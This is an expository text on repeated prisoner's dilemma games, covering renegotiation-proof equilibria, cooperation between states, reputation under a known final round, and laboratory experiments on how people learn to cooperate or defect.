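Grim trigger is an equilibrium, but it is hard to believe that people would carry out the punishment. If Bob cheats once, he and Ann each earn 25 points a round for ever instead of 40. As Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, one of them might propose to overlook the offence "just this once", and both would gain by agreeing. But if Bob expects Ann to agree, the threat no longer deters him from cheating. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that neither player would gain by abandoning the punishment alone,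 and here they would abandon it together.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin propose a stricter test. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if there is never a point where both players would rather switch to what the plan prescribes at another point. Grim trigger fails because, during the punishment, both players would rather return to cooperating, as the plan prescribes at the start.

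Eric van Damme proved in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can pass this test, though Farrell had at first thought it could not. His solution is a punishment that hurts only the cheater. If Bob cheats, he has to cooperate for a while as Ann defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If he refuses, his punishment starts again.

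With R at 40 and δ at 0.75, one round of this is enough:

| Player's choice | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Bob stays honest | 160 |
| Bob cheats, then accepts one round of punishment | 149 |
| After cheating, Bob accepts the punishment at once | 132 |
| After cheating, Bob refuses for one round, then accepts | 124 |
| Ann punishes Bob | 170 |
| Ann forgives Bob | 160 |

Ann now has no reason to accept "just this once", because she earns more by punishing Bob than by forgiving him. Bob would rather accept the punishment than delay it, but he would have done better not to cheat. Van Damme showed that, with suitably chosen punishments, cooperation passes the test for exactly the values of δ at which it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

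Renegotiation matters more in some other games. When two firms compete on price and cannot renegotiate, any division of the monopoly profit that gives each firm something can be an equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin calculate that if the firms can renegotiate, each must get almost a third. Otherwise, nothing can punish the firm with the smaller share while keeping the other firm content. Still, Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that in almost all two-player games, patient players have at least one efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test.

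The general theory is less settled than these results suggest. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty step in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly stronger conditions. Economists have proposed several competing definitions of renegotiation-proofness, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes the problem as a longstanding challenge. For the prisoner's dilemma, however, anyone can check the punishment with arithmetic. The punishment is harder to carry out in practice because Bob has to accept being exploited for a while, which amounts to admitting that he cheated. A government that denies breaking an agreement is unlikely to accept such a punishment.

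### Lengthening the shadow of the future

States have no court that can enforce their promises to one another, so the theory soon attracted political scientists. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Kenneth Oye asked when dealings between states amount to a repeated game. The states must expect to deal with each other again and must care about later payoffs, which a leader in a final term may not. Each round also must not change the payoffs of later rounds much. Decisions about military budgets usually meet this condition, because each side can respond to the other's spending the next year. A surprise attack often doesn't, because it can change what the victim can do afterwards.

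Repetition doesn't help in every kind of conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Oye points out that a driver who expects to play again may refuse to swerve now to build a reputation for toughness.

Where repetition helps, states can try to get more of it, for example by dealing with each other more often. Suppose two governments meet once a year and give next year's meeting a weight of 0.64. With R at 32, they need a weight of at least 0.72 to cooperate. If they met every six months, the weight of the next meeting would be the square root of 0.64, or 0.8, which is enough. This works only if each side finds out about cheating before the next meeting, because otherwise a cheater gets more chances to cheat.

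States can also split a large exchange into smaller steps, an idea that Oye takes from Axelrod and the economist Thomas Schelling. Oye's example is trading a billion barrels of oil for $30 billion. If the seller ships all the oil at once, the buyer can keep the $30 billion by not paying. If they divide the deal into a hundred deliveries, a buyer who cheats on the first keeps $300 million but loses the other ninety-nine deliveries. States can also reduce their weapons or withdraw from territory in steps. But the last step is still a one-shot game unless the two sides expect further business, so *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends combining small portions with an uncertain ending.

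A third approach is to link a one-off temptation to a relationship that will continue. Oye describes a government that fears a trading partner will devalue its currency, which would cause a single large loss. The government can threaten to stop cooperating on trade if that happens. Under the payoffs in the first table, for example, cooperating on trade is worth 160 points and cheating is worth 125 when R is 40 and δ is 0.75. The partner would therefore give up any one-off gain of less than 35 points to keep the trade going. With R at 32 the margin is only 3 points, so the link would offset only a very small temptation. Linking also puts the trade at risk, because a quarrel over the currency could now end cooperation on both.

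These methods work best between two parties. When many states are involved, a state that defects to punish one cheater may hurt all the others, and they may retaliate in turn. In the closing essay of the collection that includes Oye's article, Axelrod and Robert Keohane argue that international institutions can help by basing reciprocity on agreed rules. These rules can define what counts as cheating and let members punish only the offender.

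A government must also be able to change its policy in response to changes in the other side's. Oye notes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even when a rival shows restraint. Industries that compete with imports likewise resist lower tariffs, even when another country has lowered its own. A government that can't overcome such resistance can't play tit-for-tat, even if it values the future highly.

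## What happens when the players know which round is the last?

In theory, selfish players who know which round is last will defect in every round, however long the game is. In experiments, people often cooperate for much of a long game and defect near the end.

Suppose Ann and Bob play the dilemma with T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12 for exactly three rounds. In round 3 their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect, as they would in a one-shot game. In round 2, Bob could threaten to defect in round 3 if Ann defects now. But he will defect in round 3 anyway, so the threat doesn't deter her, and she defects. Bob defects for the same reason. Both therefore expect defection in rounds 2 and 3 whatever they do in round 1, so they defect in round 1 too. Each earns 75 points instead of the 120 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. This reasoning from the last round to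 the first is called backward induction, and it gives the same result for a thousand rounds.

The argument that cooperation unravels from a known last round depends on the one-shot game having only one equilibrium, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. If the last round were a stag hunt, which has more than one equilibrium, Ann and Bob could plan to hunt stag after mutual cooperation in earlier rounds and hare otherwise. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for long games with a known end, under weak conditions that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet.

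A deposit can change this. Suppose Ann and Bob each lose a deposit of 12 points if they defect in the last round. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 38 points instead of 50, which is less than the 40 from cooperating. A player who expects the other to defect still does better to defect, earning 13 points instead of 12. The last round is now a stag hunt, and a player who cheats earlier can lose 27 points there if both players then defect instead of cooperating. Someone has to hold the deposits. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism and shows that it can significantly enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes.

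Backward induction also requires the players to know a lot about each other. To defect in round 3, Ann only has to understand her own payoffs. To defect in round 2, she must also expect Bob to defect in round 3 whatever she does. To defect in round 1, she must expect Bob to have worked out the same thing about her. Each extra round adds another step of reasoning about the other player. The full argument therefore assumes common knowledge of the players' rationality, the payoffs and the end date, meaning that both players know these things, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

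### A small chance of meeting a reciprocator

A small doubt about the other player can be enough to restore cooperation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) supposed that Bob sees a small chance that Ann can only play tit-for-tat. If Ann is selfish and cheats early on, she reveals that she is selfish, and both players defect for the rest of the game. If she imitates tit-for-tat instead, Bob can't tell which kind of player she is and has a reason to keep cooperating. With many rounds left, his continued cooperation is worth more to her than the gain from cheating him once.

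The three-round game can show how this works if Ann and Bob each have this doubt about the other. Suppose that Bob, if he is selfish, plans to cooperate in rounds 1 and 2 and defect in round 3. Ann's expected points depend on when she first defects and on the chance that Bob is a tit-for-tat player:

| Ann first defects in | 10% chance of tit-for-tat | 50% chance of tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 100 | 100 |
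| Round 2 | 115 | 115 |
| Round 3 | 107.5 | 117.5 |
| Never | 94.8 | 106 |

If the chance is 50 per cent, Ann does best to wait until round 3 to defect. The same is true for Bob, so cooperating until the last round is an equilibrium. If the chance were 10 per cent, Ann would defect in round 2. The break-even chance is 40 per cent.

A much smaller chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player can support some cooperation if selfish players sometimes defect early, because each cooperative move then makes it more likely that the partner is a tit-for-tat player. Suppose the chance is 19 per cent and selfish players cooperate in round 1 about a third of the time. A partner who cooperates in round 1 then has a 40 per cent chance of being a tit-for-tat player, which is just enough to keep round 2 cooperative. The effect builds up in longer games. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues,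 1996) gives equations for working backwards through such a game. By these equations, cooperation can begin in a ten-round game with Ann and Bob's payoffs when the chance is only about 1.3 per cent.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and q but not on the length of the game. If we set aside equilibria that both players could improve on by moving to another, nobody defects while more than

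3 + (2 + 2g + 4ℓ)/q

rounds remain. With Ann and Bob's payoffs and a q of 10 per cent, this comes to 71 rounds. They would therefore cooperate for at least the first 29 rounds of a hundred-round game, and for at least the first 929 rounds of a thousand-round game. The true number of rounds with defection may be far smaller. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which the formula yields ten rounds even though Bob is certain that Ann plays tit-for-tat, and he would then defect only in the last round.

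Ann doesn't have to fool Bob for this to work. If Bob knows that she is selfish but she isn't sure that he knows, she still has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, and he gains by playing along.

The result depends on the kind of doubt players have. If they suspect only that their partner might enjoy mutual cooperation, long cooperation is possible but not certain, and it requires both players to have this doubt. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that other assumptions about irrational players can support almost any outcome of a long game. The model therefore shows how selfish people could cooperate, but we can use it to make firm predictions only if we know what players suspect about each other.

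### Doubt about the end date

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, showed that players can cooperate if there is slight doubt about the number of rounds. In his model, the players always know the length of the game to within a fixed number of rounds, and nearly always know it exactly. Each also knows that the other knows, and so on, but only for a number of layers equal to a small fraction of the game's length. In a hundred-round game with a fraction of 5 per cent, that is five layers. Backward induction uses up these layers as it works back from the end, so it can undo cooperation in the last few rounds but stops long before the first. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, doubt of at most one round either way was enough.

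*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) found that cooperation can also survive when each player privately knows a deadline by which the game must end, even if the two deadlines are closely related. Neyman's result, like the folk theorem, allows almost any outcome, so it shows only that cooperation is possible.

### Testing the reputation model

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues by changing what players could believe about their partners. Each person made 200 choices, either in 200 one-shot games or in twenty ten-round games with a new partner for each game. In some of the ten-round sessions, the partner had either a one-in-two or a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a computer that played tit-for-tat.

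Cooperation was highest when the computer was a likely partner and lowest in the one-shot games, according to the review in Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. By the end of the sessions of ten-round games, more than 60 per cent of people cooperated in the first round and fewer than 10 per cent in the last, much as the reputation model predicts. But some people kept cooperating in one-shot games, where a reputation is useless. Andreoni and Miller called this "homemade altruism" and concluded that many people with a reputation for cooperating deserve it.

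Cooper and colleagues found less support for the reputation model. In their two ten-round games, cooperation fell more slowly than the model predicts, and 20 to 27 per cent of people still cooperated in the last round. They estimated from one-shot games that 12 or 13 per cent of people were altruists, too few to explain the cooperation in the repeated games. They concluded that neither reputation nor altruism alone could explain their results. However, people who play only two repeated games have little time to learn.

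Studies that gave people more time to learn seemed to contradict each other. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 ten-round games, and players came to plan their defections earlier. The average round in which they intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, defection came later with experience, as the average round of the first defection rose from below 2 to above 5.

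### Why cooperation can rise and unravel at the same time

Embrey and colleagues explained this contradiction by reanalysing five earlier experiments, with 340 participants, and running a new one with 212 students at New York University. The students played 20 or 30 games, each with a new, randomly drawn partner. Joint cooperation always paid 51 points and joint defection 39. T was 63 and S was 22 in the easy version, compared with 87 and 5 in the difficult version.

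To compare the games, Embrey and colleagues calculated how sure a player must be of the partner before grim trigger does as well as always defecting. If p is the chance that the partner plays grim trigger and H is the number of rounds, grim trigger earns pH − (1 − p)ℓ and always defecting earns p(1 + g). The two are equal when

p = ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g).

The table gives this break-even chance and the cooperation rates in games 1 to 15 and games 16 to 30.

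| Version | Break-even chance | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% |

A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly because the players have more to gain from it, while a player who uses grim trigger can still be cheated only once. First-round cooperation was not statistically different between the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game, which have the same break-even chance. If people cooperated more in longer games because they struggle to reason back through so many rounds, as researchers had often supposed, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game.

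Nearly everyone had learned to defect in the last round. This is evidence against using a solution concept from *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) to describe behaviour. Under this concept, players follow a plan with the same probability throughout the game, so they can't abandon it only at the end. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium when (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). Three of the four games meet this condition, yet cooperation in the last round almost disappeared in all of them.

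With experience, most students settled on threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of 6 cooperates through round 5 and then defects for the rest of the game, switching earlier if the partner defects first. The share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 60 per cent in the first game to 85 per cent in the last, and it also rose in every earlier experiment that Embrey and colleagues could check.

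Learning these strategies has two opposing effects on when players first defect. Beginners often defect early and then try to cooperate again. As they stop doing this, cooperation in the early rounds rises and the average first defection comes later. But the best reply to a partner who will defect in round 6 is to defect in round 5, so thresholds gradually move earlier. In the easy eight-round game, the average first defection hardly moved between the two halves of the experiment. Among pairs in which both players cooperated in round 1, however, it came earlier with experience. The round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier every ten games.

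Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated a thousand games to see how cooperation might develop. Cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent in three of the four versions. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation declined slowly and stayed above 80 per cent for a long time. When the simulated players from that game received the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10 per cent within fifty games, so the payoffs mattered more than how these students learned.

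Unravelling is slow in the easy game partly because a player loses little by choosing the wrong threshold. This fits the economist Roy Radner's idea that players may be content to come close to the best possible result. For example, if Bob played grim trigger for a hundred rounds, Ann would give up only 10 points out of about 4,000 by never defecting.

### Four hundred games in a month

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) followed people for much longer. The researchers recruited 113 workers on Mechanical Turk to play twenty ten-round games a day for twenty weekdays in August 2015, with a new random partner in each game. The payoffs were T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1. The 94 people who finished played 375 games each on average.

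For about a week, players first defected in gradually earlier rounds, as in the New York experiment. After day 7, Mao and colleagues could detect no further change from one day to the next. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 per cent throughout the month.

The reason seems to be that 36 of the 94 players, or 38 per cent, rarely defected first. Mao and colleagues call them resilient cooperators. From day 7 on, in at least 80 per cent of games, each of them cooperated until the partner defected. As a result, they earned less on average than the other players from day 2 on. Others started out the same way but gave up. One of them wrote, "I was only being cheated over and over again in the final rounds".

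A calculation with these payoffs shows how resilient cooperators can stop the unravelling. Suppose 40 per cent of players are resilient and all the others first defect in the same round. Ann can defect one round before the others, or wait until round 10 and hope her partner is resilient.

| Others first defect in | Ann defects one round earlier | Ann waits until round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 9 | 48 | 47.2 |
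| Round 8 | 46 | 46 |
| Round 7 | 44 | 44.8 |

Once the others defect as early as round 7, Ann does better by waiting, so thresholds should settle at about round 8. In the experiment, players who were not resilient first defected in round 8.2 on average during the stable period.

In simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation among the other players collapsed completely when fewer than about 10 per cent of players were resilient. The same arithmetic gives this figure, because if the other non-resilient players always defect, cooperating until the last round is worthwhile only when the resilient share is above ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ), which is one-tenth here.

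### Does cooperation eventually disappear?

Mao and colleagues took an earlier version of the New York study to predict that cooperation would eventually unravel completely. In the 2017 version, Embrey and colleagues are more cautious and accept that cooperation might settle above zero in games that favour it. Mao and colleagues' game favours cooperation even more than the easy eight-round game does, because its break-even chance is 11 per cent, compared with 19 per cent. The two studies are compatible for games like these.

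They are harder to reconcile for the middle two games in the New York experiment. By the formula above, cooperation could survive in these games if about 30 per cent of players were resilient, yet in the simulations of Embrey and colleagues it falls below 10 per cent. The disagreement is therefore about how many people would refuse to defect first in those games, and for how long. Mao and colleagues expect the share of resilient players to depend on the payoffs and the number of rounds. Their figure of 38 per cent may also be unusually high. Their players could have guessed that they would keep meeting the same fifty or so people for a month, and some said they cooperated because the experiment was so long.

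The stability that Mao and colleagues observed is also less certain than their simulations suggest. Cooperation lasted for 4,000 games in the simulations, but only because the resilient players could never give up. In the experiment, the stable period covered about 280 games, and a test that compares one day with the next can miss a slow decline. Still, 280 games is far more than any student played in New York, and is good evidence that cooperation can last when the game is long and the temptation is moderate. Cooperation did not last in the difficult four-round game, where only 7 per cent of choices were cooperative by the thirtieth game.

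## Do people learn to cooperate, and in which games?

People learn to cooperate in repeated games where cooperating would be worthwhile even if many partners defected. In other games, they often cooperate at first but learn to stop. Experimenters saw this clearly only after they let people play many supergames in a row, because people respond only weakly to the probability of another round in their first supergame.

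### Games with a random ending

In a game with a random ending, a die roll or a computer determines after each round whether the same two players play another. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. They found that 19 per cent of people cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 0.105, and only 36 per cent did when it was 0.895. In their second study, in 1983, people cooperated less when the chance was 0.895 than when it was 0.5. But the participants played against an experimenter who followed a fixed strategy, and their pay was not proportional to their points.

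Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play one another for money. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in front of the group after every round, and the chance of another round with the same partner was 0, one-half or three-quarters. No two students were paired more than once, and the order of the pairings prevented anyone's choices from influencing a later partner through other people. After the first three games at each probability, students cooperated in 9 per cent of their choices when games lasted one round, about 27 per cent when the chance of another round was one-half, and 38 per cent when it was three-quarters.

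A higher δ also makes games longer on average, so people might cooperate more just because they expect more rounds. To check this, Dal Bó had people in the other half of the sessions play games of exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths of the three random-ending games.

| | Random ending | Known ending |
|---|---|---|
| First round, two rounds expected | 31% | 13% |
| Second round, two rounds expected | 26% | 7% |
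| First round, four rounds expected | 46% | 35% |
| Fourth round, four rounds expected | 35% | 11% |

Cooperation was higher with a random ending in every comparison, and the gap was widest in the round that players in the fixed-length games knew was their last. Later experiments had more mixed results. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, a study of group contributions by Lugovskyy and colleagues found that cooperation was no higher overall with a random ending, although it fell more from the first round to the last when the length was fixed.

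Dal Bó also tested whether people respond to the exact payoffs. Half of the sessions used a game in which joint cooperation is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.54, and the rest used a game where 0.45 is enough. With δ at 0.5, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds in the first game and 19 per cent in the second. The theory correctly predicted which game would have more cooperation, but most pairs failed to cooperate even in the second game.

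### Six games, played many times

Dal Bó's students played at most ten paid supergames under each rule. To see what happens with more experience, Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students at New York University play one game repeatedly for about 50 minutes, with a new random partner for each supergame. Each student played between 23 and 77 supergames, depending on the session. The payoffs were those of the grim-trigger examples, with R at 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 0.5 or 0.75. They ran three sessions for each of the six combinations of R and δ.

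| δ | R | Cooperated in round 1 of first supergame | Cooperated in round 1, all supergames | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 34% | 10% | Down |
| 0.5 | 40 | 54% | 19% | Down |
| 0.5 | 48 | 57% | 39% | Down |
| 0.75 | 32 | 34% | 26% | Down |
| 0.75 | 40 | 37% | 61% | Up |
| 0.75 | 48 | 57% | 85% | Up |

The first of these games is the only one in which cooperation is never an equilibrium. In that game, first-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent in supergames that began within the first ten rounds of the session to about 5 per cent in those that began after 110 rounds. The later rate is close to that of experienced players in one-shot games.

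Cooperation is an equilibrium in the other five games, but people did not always learn to cooperate in them. Cooperation fell from the first supergame to the last in eight of the 15 sessions with these games and rose in the other seven. All three sessions with the most favourable game, where R was 48 and δ was 0.75, reached high cooperation.

An hour in a laboratory may be too short to show what behaviour people eventually settle into. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each student's choices and used it to simulate 1,000 sessions of each game. After each supergame, the simulated players revise their beliefs about how many partners play tit-for-tat and how many always defect. Over the length of the experiment, the average simulated cooperation rate was typically within about five percentage points of the real one. In the long run, simulated cooperation was almost universal in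 the most favourable game, stayed near 40 per cent when R was 48 and δ was 0.5, and fell to one-shot levels in the three least favourable games.

### Why the early experiments found so little

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey supports the view that the early experimenters stopped too soon. It pools data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants. Dal Bó and Fréchette used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with Roth and Murnighan's 1978 payoffs, where g and ℓ are both 0.5.

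| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's result | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate, first supergame | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate, seventh supergame | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate, fifteenth supergame | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Raising δ, the probability that the game continues after each round, from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first supergame, similar to the 17 points that Roth and Murnighan found. By the fifteenth supergame, the increase is 61 points. The effect grows because, with experience, people cooperate less when the game will probably end after one round and more when it will probably continue.

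About two-thirds of the choices in the survey come from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette wrote or co-wrote. The main results held when they used only other people's data.

The survey also confirms that whether cooperation is an equilibrium is a poor guide to how much people will cooperate. In games where it is not an equilibrium, the cooperation rate falls from 34 per cent in the first supergame to 14 per cent in the seventh. In games where it is, the average rate barely changes, from 51 to 49 per cent, but that average combines games where nearly everyone cooperates with games where hardly anyone does.

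### How sure must a player be of the partner?

The grim-trigger threshold leaves out the risk that the partner defects, which a player who meets a stranger has to consider.

Suppose Ann thinks that Bob plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects, and she is choosing between the same two strategies. If Bob plays grim trigger, she earns 1/(1 − δ) by doing the same and 1 + g by always defecting. Grim trigger therefore gains her the difference, which simplifies to δ/(1 − δ) − g. If Bob always defects, grim trigger costs her ℓ in the first round, and after that both strategies earn nothing. Grim trigger is the better choice when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

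p × [δ/(1 − δ) − g] ≥ (1 − p) × ℓ.

The two sides are equal when

p = ℓ/[δ/(1 − δ) − g + ℓ].

This is the break-even share, the proportion of cooperators that Ann must expect before cooperating is worthwhile for her. The formula is the same as the one for games with a known end, except that the expected number of later rounds, δ/(1 − δ), replaces the known number.

Cooperation is risk dominant when grim trigger is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to use either strategy. Setting p to one-half turns the condition into δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g + ℓ, or

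δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

This condition is stricter than the grim-trigger threshold because it includes ℓ. With R at 32, 40 and 48, δ must be at least 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39 respectively to meet it, compared with 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08 for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

A player who cooperates with someone who always defects loses 13 points in each of the six games, by getting 12 instead of 25 once. The gain varies a great deal across the games.

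| δ | R | Gain if partner plays grim trigger | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | −11 | None |
| 0.5 | 40 | 5 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 21 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 35 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 67 | 16% |

When δ is 0.75 and R is 32, a player risks 13 points to gain 3, so cooperating makes sense only if at least 81 per cent of partners will cooperate. Only 34 per cent of students cooperated at the start, so the rest had no reason to join them. When R was 40, almost the same share cooperated at the start, 37 per cent, but the share needed was only 27 per cent, so cooperators did better than defectors and cooperation spread.

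Comparing the starting rate with the break-even share correctly predicts whether cooperation rises or falls in five of the six games. The exception is the game with R at 48 and δ at 0.5, where cooperation fell even though 57 per cent of students cooperated at first and the break-even share was only 38 per cent. One reason may be that half of these supergames end after a single round, before anyone can punish a defector. For each extra round in one supergame, students in this game were about two percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next, the largest such effect in the six games.

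Across the survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that by the fifteenth supergame 63 per cent of people cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk dominant and 20 per cent where it was not. But cooperation can be low even where it is risk dominant, as it is in all three of the survey's games with a δ of 0.875. In one, g and ℓ are both a third, the break-even share is about 5 per cent, and 86 per cent of people cooperated in the seventh supergame. In the other two, the break-even shares are 29 and 35 per cent, and about a third of people cooperated. High cooperation seems to require a break-even share well below one-half.

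The calculation includes only two strategies, always defect and grim trigger, but this simplifies less than it may appear. Tit-for-tat gives the same break-even share as grim trigger because both do equally well against a player who always defects. These three strategies together account for most of the play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey lists strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell whether the break-even share predicts cooperation better than the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, because the two measures move together too closely in the existing experiments.

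### Testing the break-even share

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) tested whether the break-even share could predict behaviour in new games. They increased strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about which strategy the others will use, by adding players. A player earned $20 in a round if everyone cooperated, but a single defector was enough to spoil cooperation for the rest. Cooperating cost a player either $9 or $1 a round, whatever the others did, and δ was 0.75.

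With two players and a cost of $9, a player should cooperate if the partner is at least 33 per cent likely to cooperate. With four players, there must be at least a 33 per cent chance that all three others cooperate. If they decide independently, each must be at least 69 per cent likely to cooperate, because 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.33. At a cost of $1, each of the others must be at least 33 per cent likely to cooperate in a group of four, and at least 69 per cent likely in a group of ten. The table gives the results for the last five of 20 supergames.

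| Players | Cost of cooperating | Break-even share | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 18% |

The first two rows have the same break-even share, as do the last two, so that share alone would predict equal cooperation within each pair. Cooperation in the first two rows is nearly equal in later rounds but differs in the first, because people try cooperating more often when it costs only a dollar, even in a larger group. The break-even share is therefore better at predicting whether cooperation lasts than whether people attempt it.

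Vespa and colleagues also changed the size of the group halfway through some sessions, keeping the cost at $9. When groups shrank from four players to two, first-round cooperation jumped from 18 to 60 per cent at once and stayed there. When groups grew from two to four, first-round cooperation was 60 per cent in the first four-player supergame and fell to 17 per cent by the tenth. People whose groups grew seem to have carried over their expectations from the smaller groups and changed them only after several disappointing supergames.

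### Talking before the game

If doubt about the partner prevents cooperation, conversation should help by reducing that doubt. In the four-player game where cooperating cost $9, Vespa and colleagues let some groups exchange written messages before each of the last ten supergames. Cooperation rose from 4 to 99 per cent in first rounds and from 1 to 81 per cent in later rounds.

They then repeated the test with δ at 0.5. In that game, grim trigger does no better than defection even for a player who is certain that everyone else will cooperate, and any doubt makes defection better. With messages, 30 per cent of people cooperated in the first round and only 4 per cent in later rounds. Talk can help players reach an existing equilibrium, but here it could not make up for how little future rounds mattered.

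Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, measured what talk does to people's expectations. At the University of Potsdam, 132 students played five supergames with T = 100, R = 90, P = 80 and a δ of 0.75. The sucker's payoff was either 70 or 0, and some pairs could chat for a minute before each supergame. In the first and last supergames, Andres asked players how likely their partner was to cooperate. These are the results for the last supergame:

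| S | Chat | Break-even share | Average belief | Cooperated in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | No | 33% | 41% | 53% |
| 0 | No | 80% | 16% | 19% |
| 70 | Yes | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 0 | Yes | 80% | 68% | 70% |

The sucker's payoff has no effect on whether cooperation is an equilibrium, yet people cooperated much less when it was 0, with or without chat. In three of the four rows, most people chose the action with the higher expected payoff given the average belief. In the last row, the average belief is below the break-even share, but half of these players put the chance of cooperation at 85 per cent or more, which is enough to justify cooperating.

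The players who could chat and had an S of 0 also became less trusting. Their average belief fell from 85 per cent in the first supergame to 68 per cent in the last, and their cooperation fell from 87 to 70 per cent. A minute of chat persuaded most beginners to cooperate, but it could not fully sustain cooperation when players lost so much from a single betrayal.

Andres asked people about their beliefs after they had chosen and did not pay them for accuracy, so some may have stated beliefs that fitted their choices. The comparison between chat and no chat is more reliable because it depends on which sessions people happened to join. The messages also show that talk had not removed players' doubts altogether, since in one of the two main types of conversation they discussed risk and trust as well as the cooperative option.

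### Playing against a known robot

Another way to remove doubt about the partner is to have people play against a computer whose strategy they know. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, explained grim trigger to people and then had them play many supergames against a program that used it. With their payoffs (T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15), a player who wants the most points should cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and defect in every round if it is below.

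People responded strongly to δ. In one group of students, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent when δ was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. The rise was much steeper than Duffy and colleagues would expect from the survey of games between people. This difference suggests that doubt about the partner normally weakens the effect of δ.

But doubt explains only some failures to cooperate. In a second group of students, 22 per cent defected in the first round when δ was 0.85, although they knew that the program would cooperate as long as they did. Only 1 to 3 per cent of people, depending on the group, made the best choice in every round, and only 3 to 8 per cent made it at least 95 per cent of the time.

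Two mistakes were common. Between 40 and 54 per cent of people cooperated at least once after they had defected, when the program was certain to defect for the rest of the supergame. Each time, they lost 15 points and could gain nothing. Many people also cooperated for a while and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. This was a mistake because the chance of another round never changed.

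This second mistake matters for how researchers interpret games between people. A player who defects after several rounds of joint cooperation may have lost trust or made a slip, but Duffy and colleagues' results show that the player can also be betting that the game is about to end, even when it is designed to have no predictable end.

### What do people learn?

Players might be learning how the rules work, what long-run cooperation is worth, or what kind of people they are likely to meet. All three can change behaviour at the same time, and a rising or falling cooperation rate doesn't show which is responsible.

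The robot experiment gives the clearest evidence about how people learn the rules, because the players had nothing to learn about their partner. With practice, they cooperated less often after having defected, so they were coming to understand the game better. But they also gambled on the ending more often, so experience can teach people the wrong lesson too.

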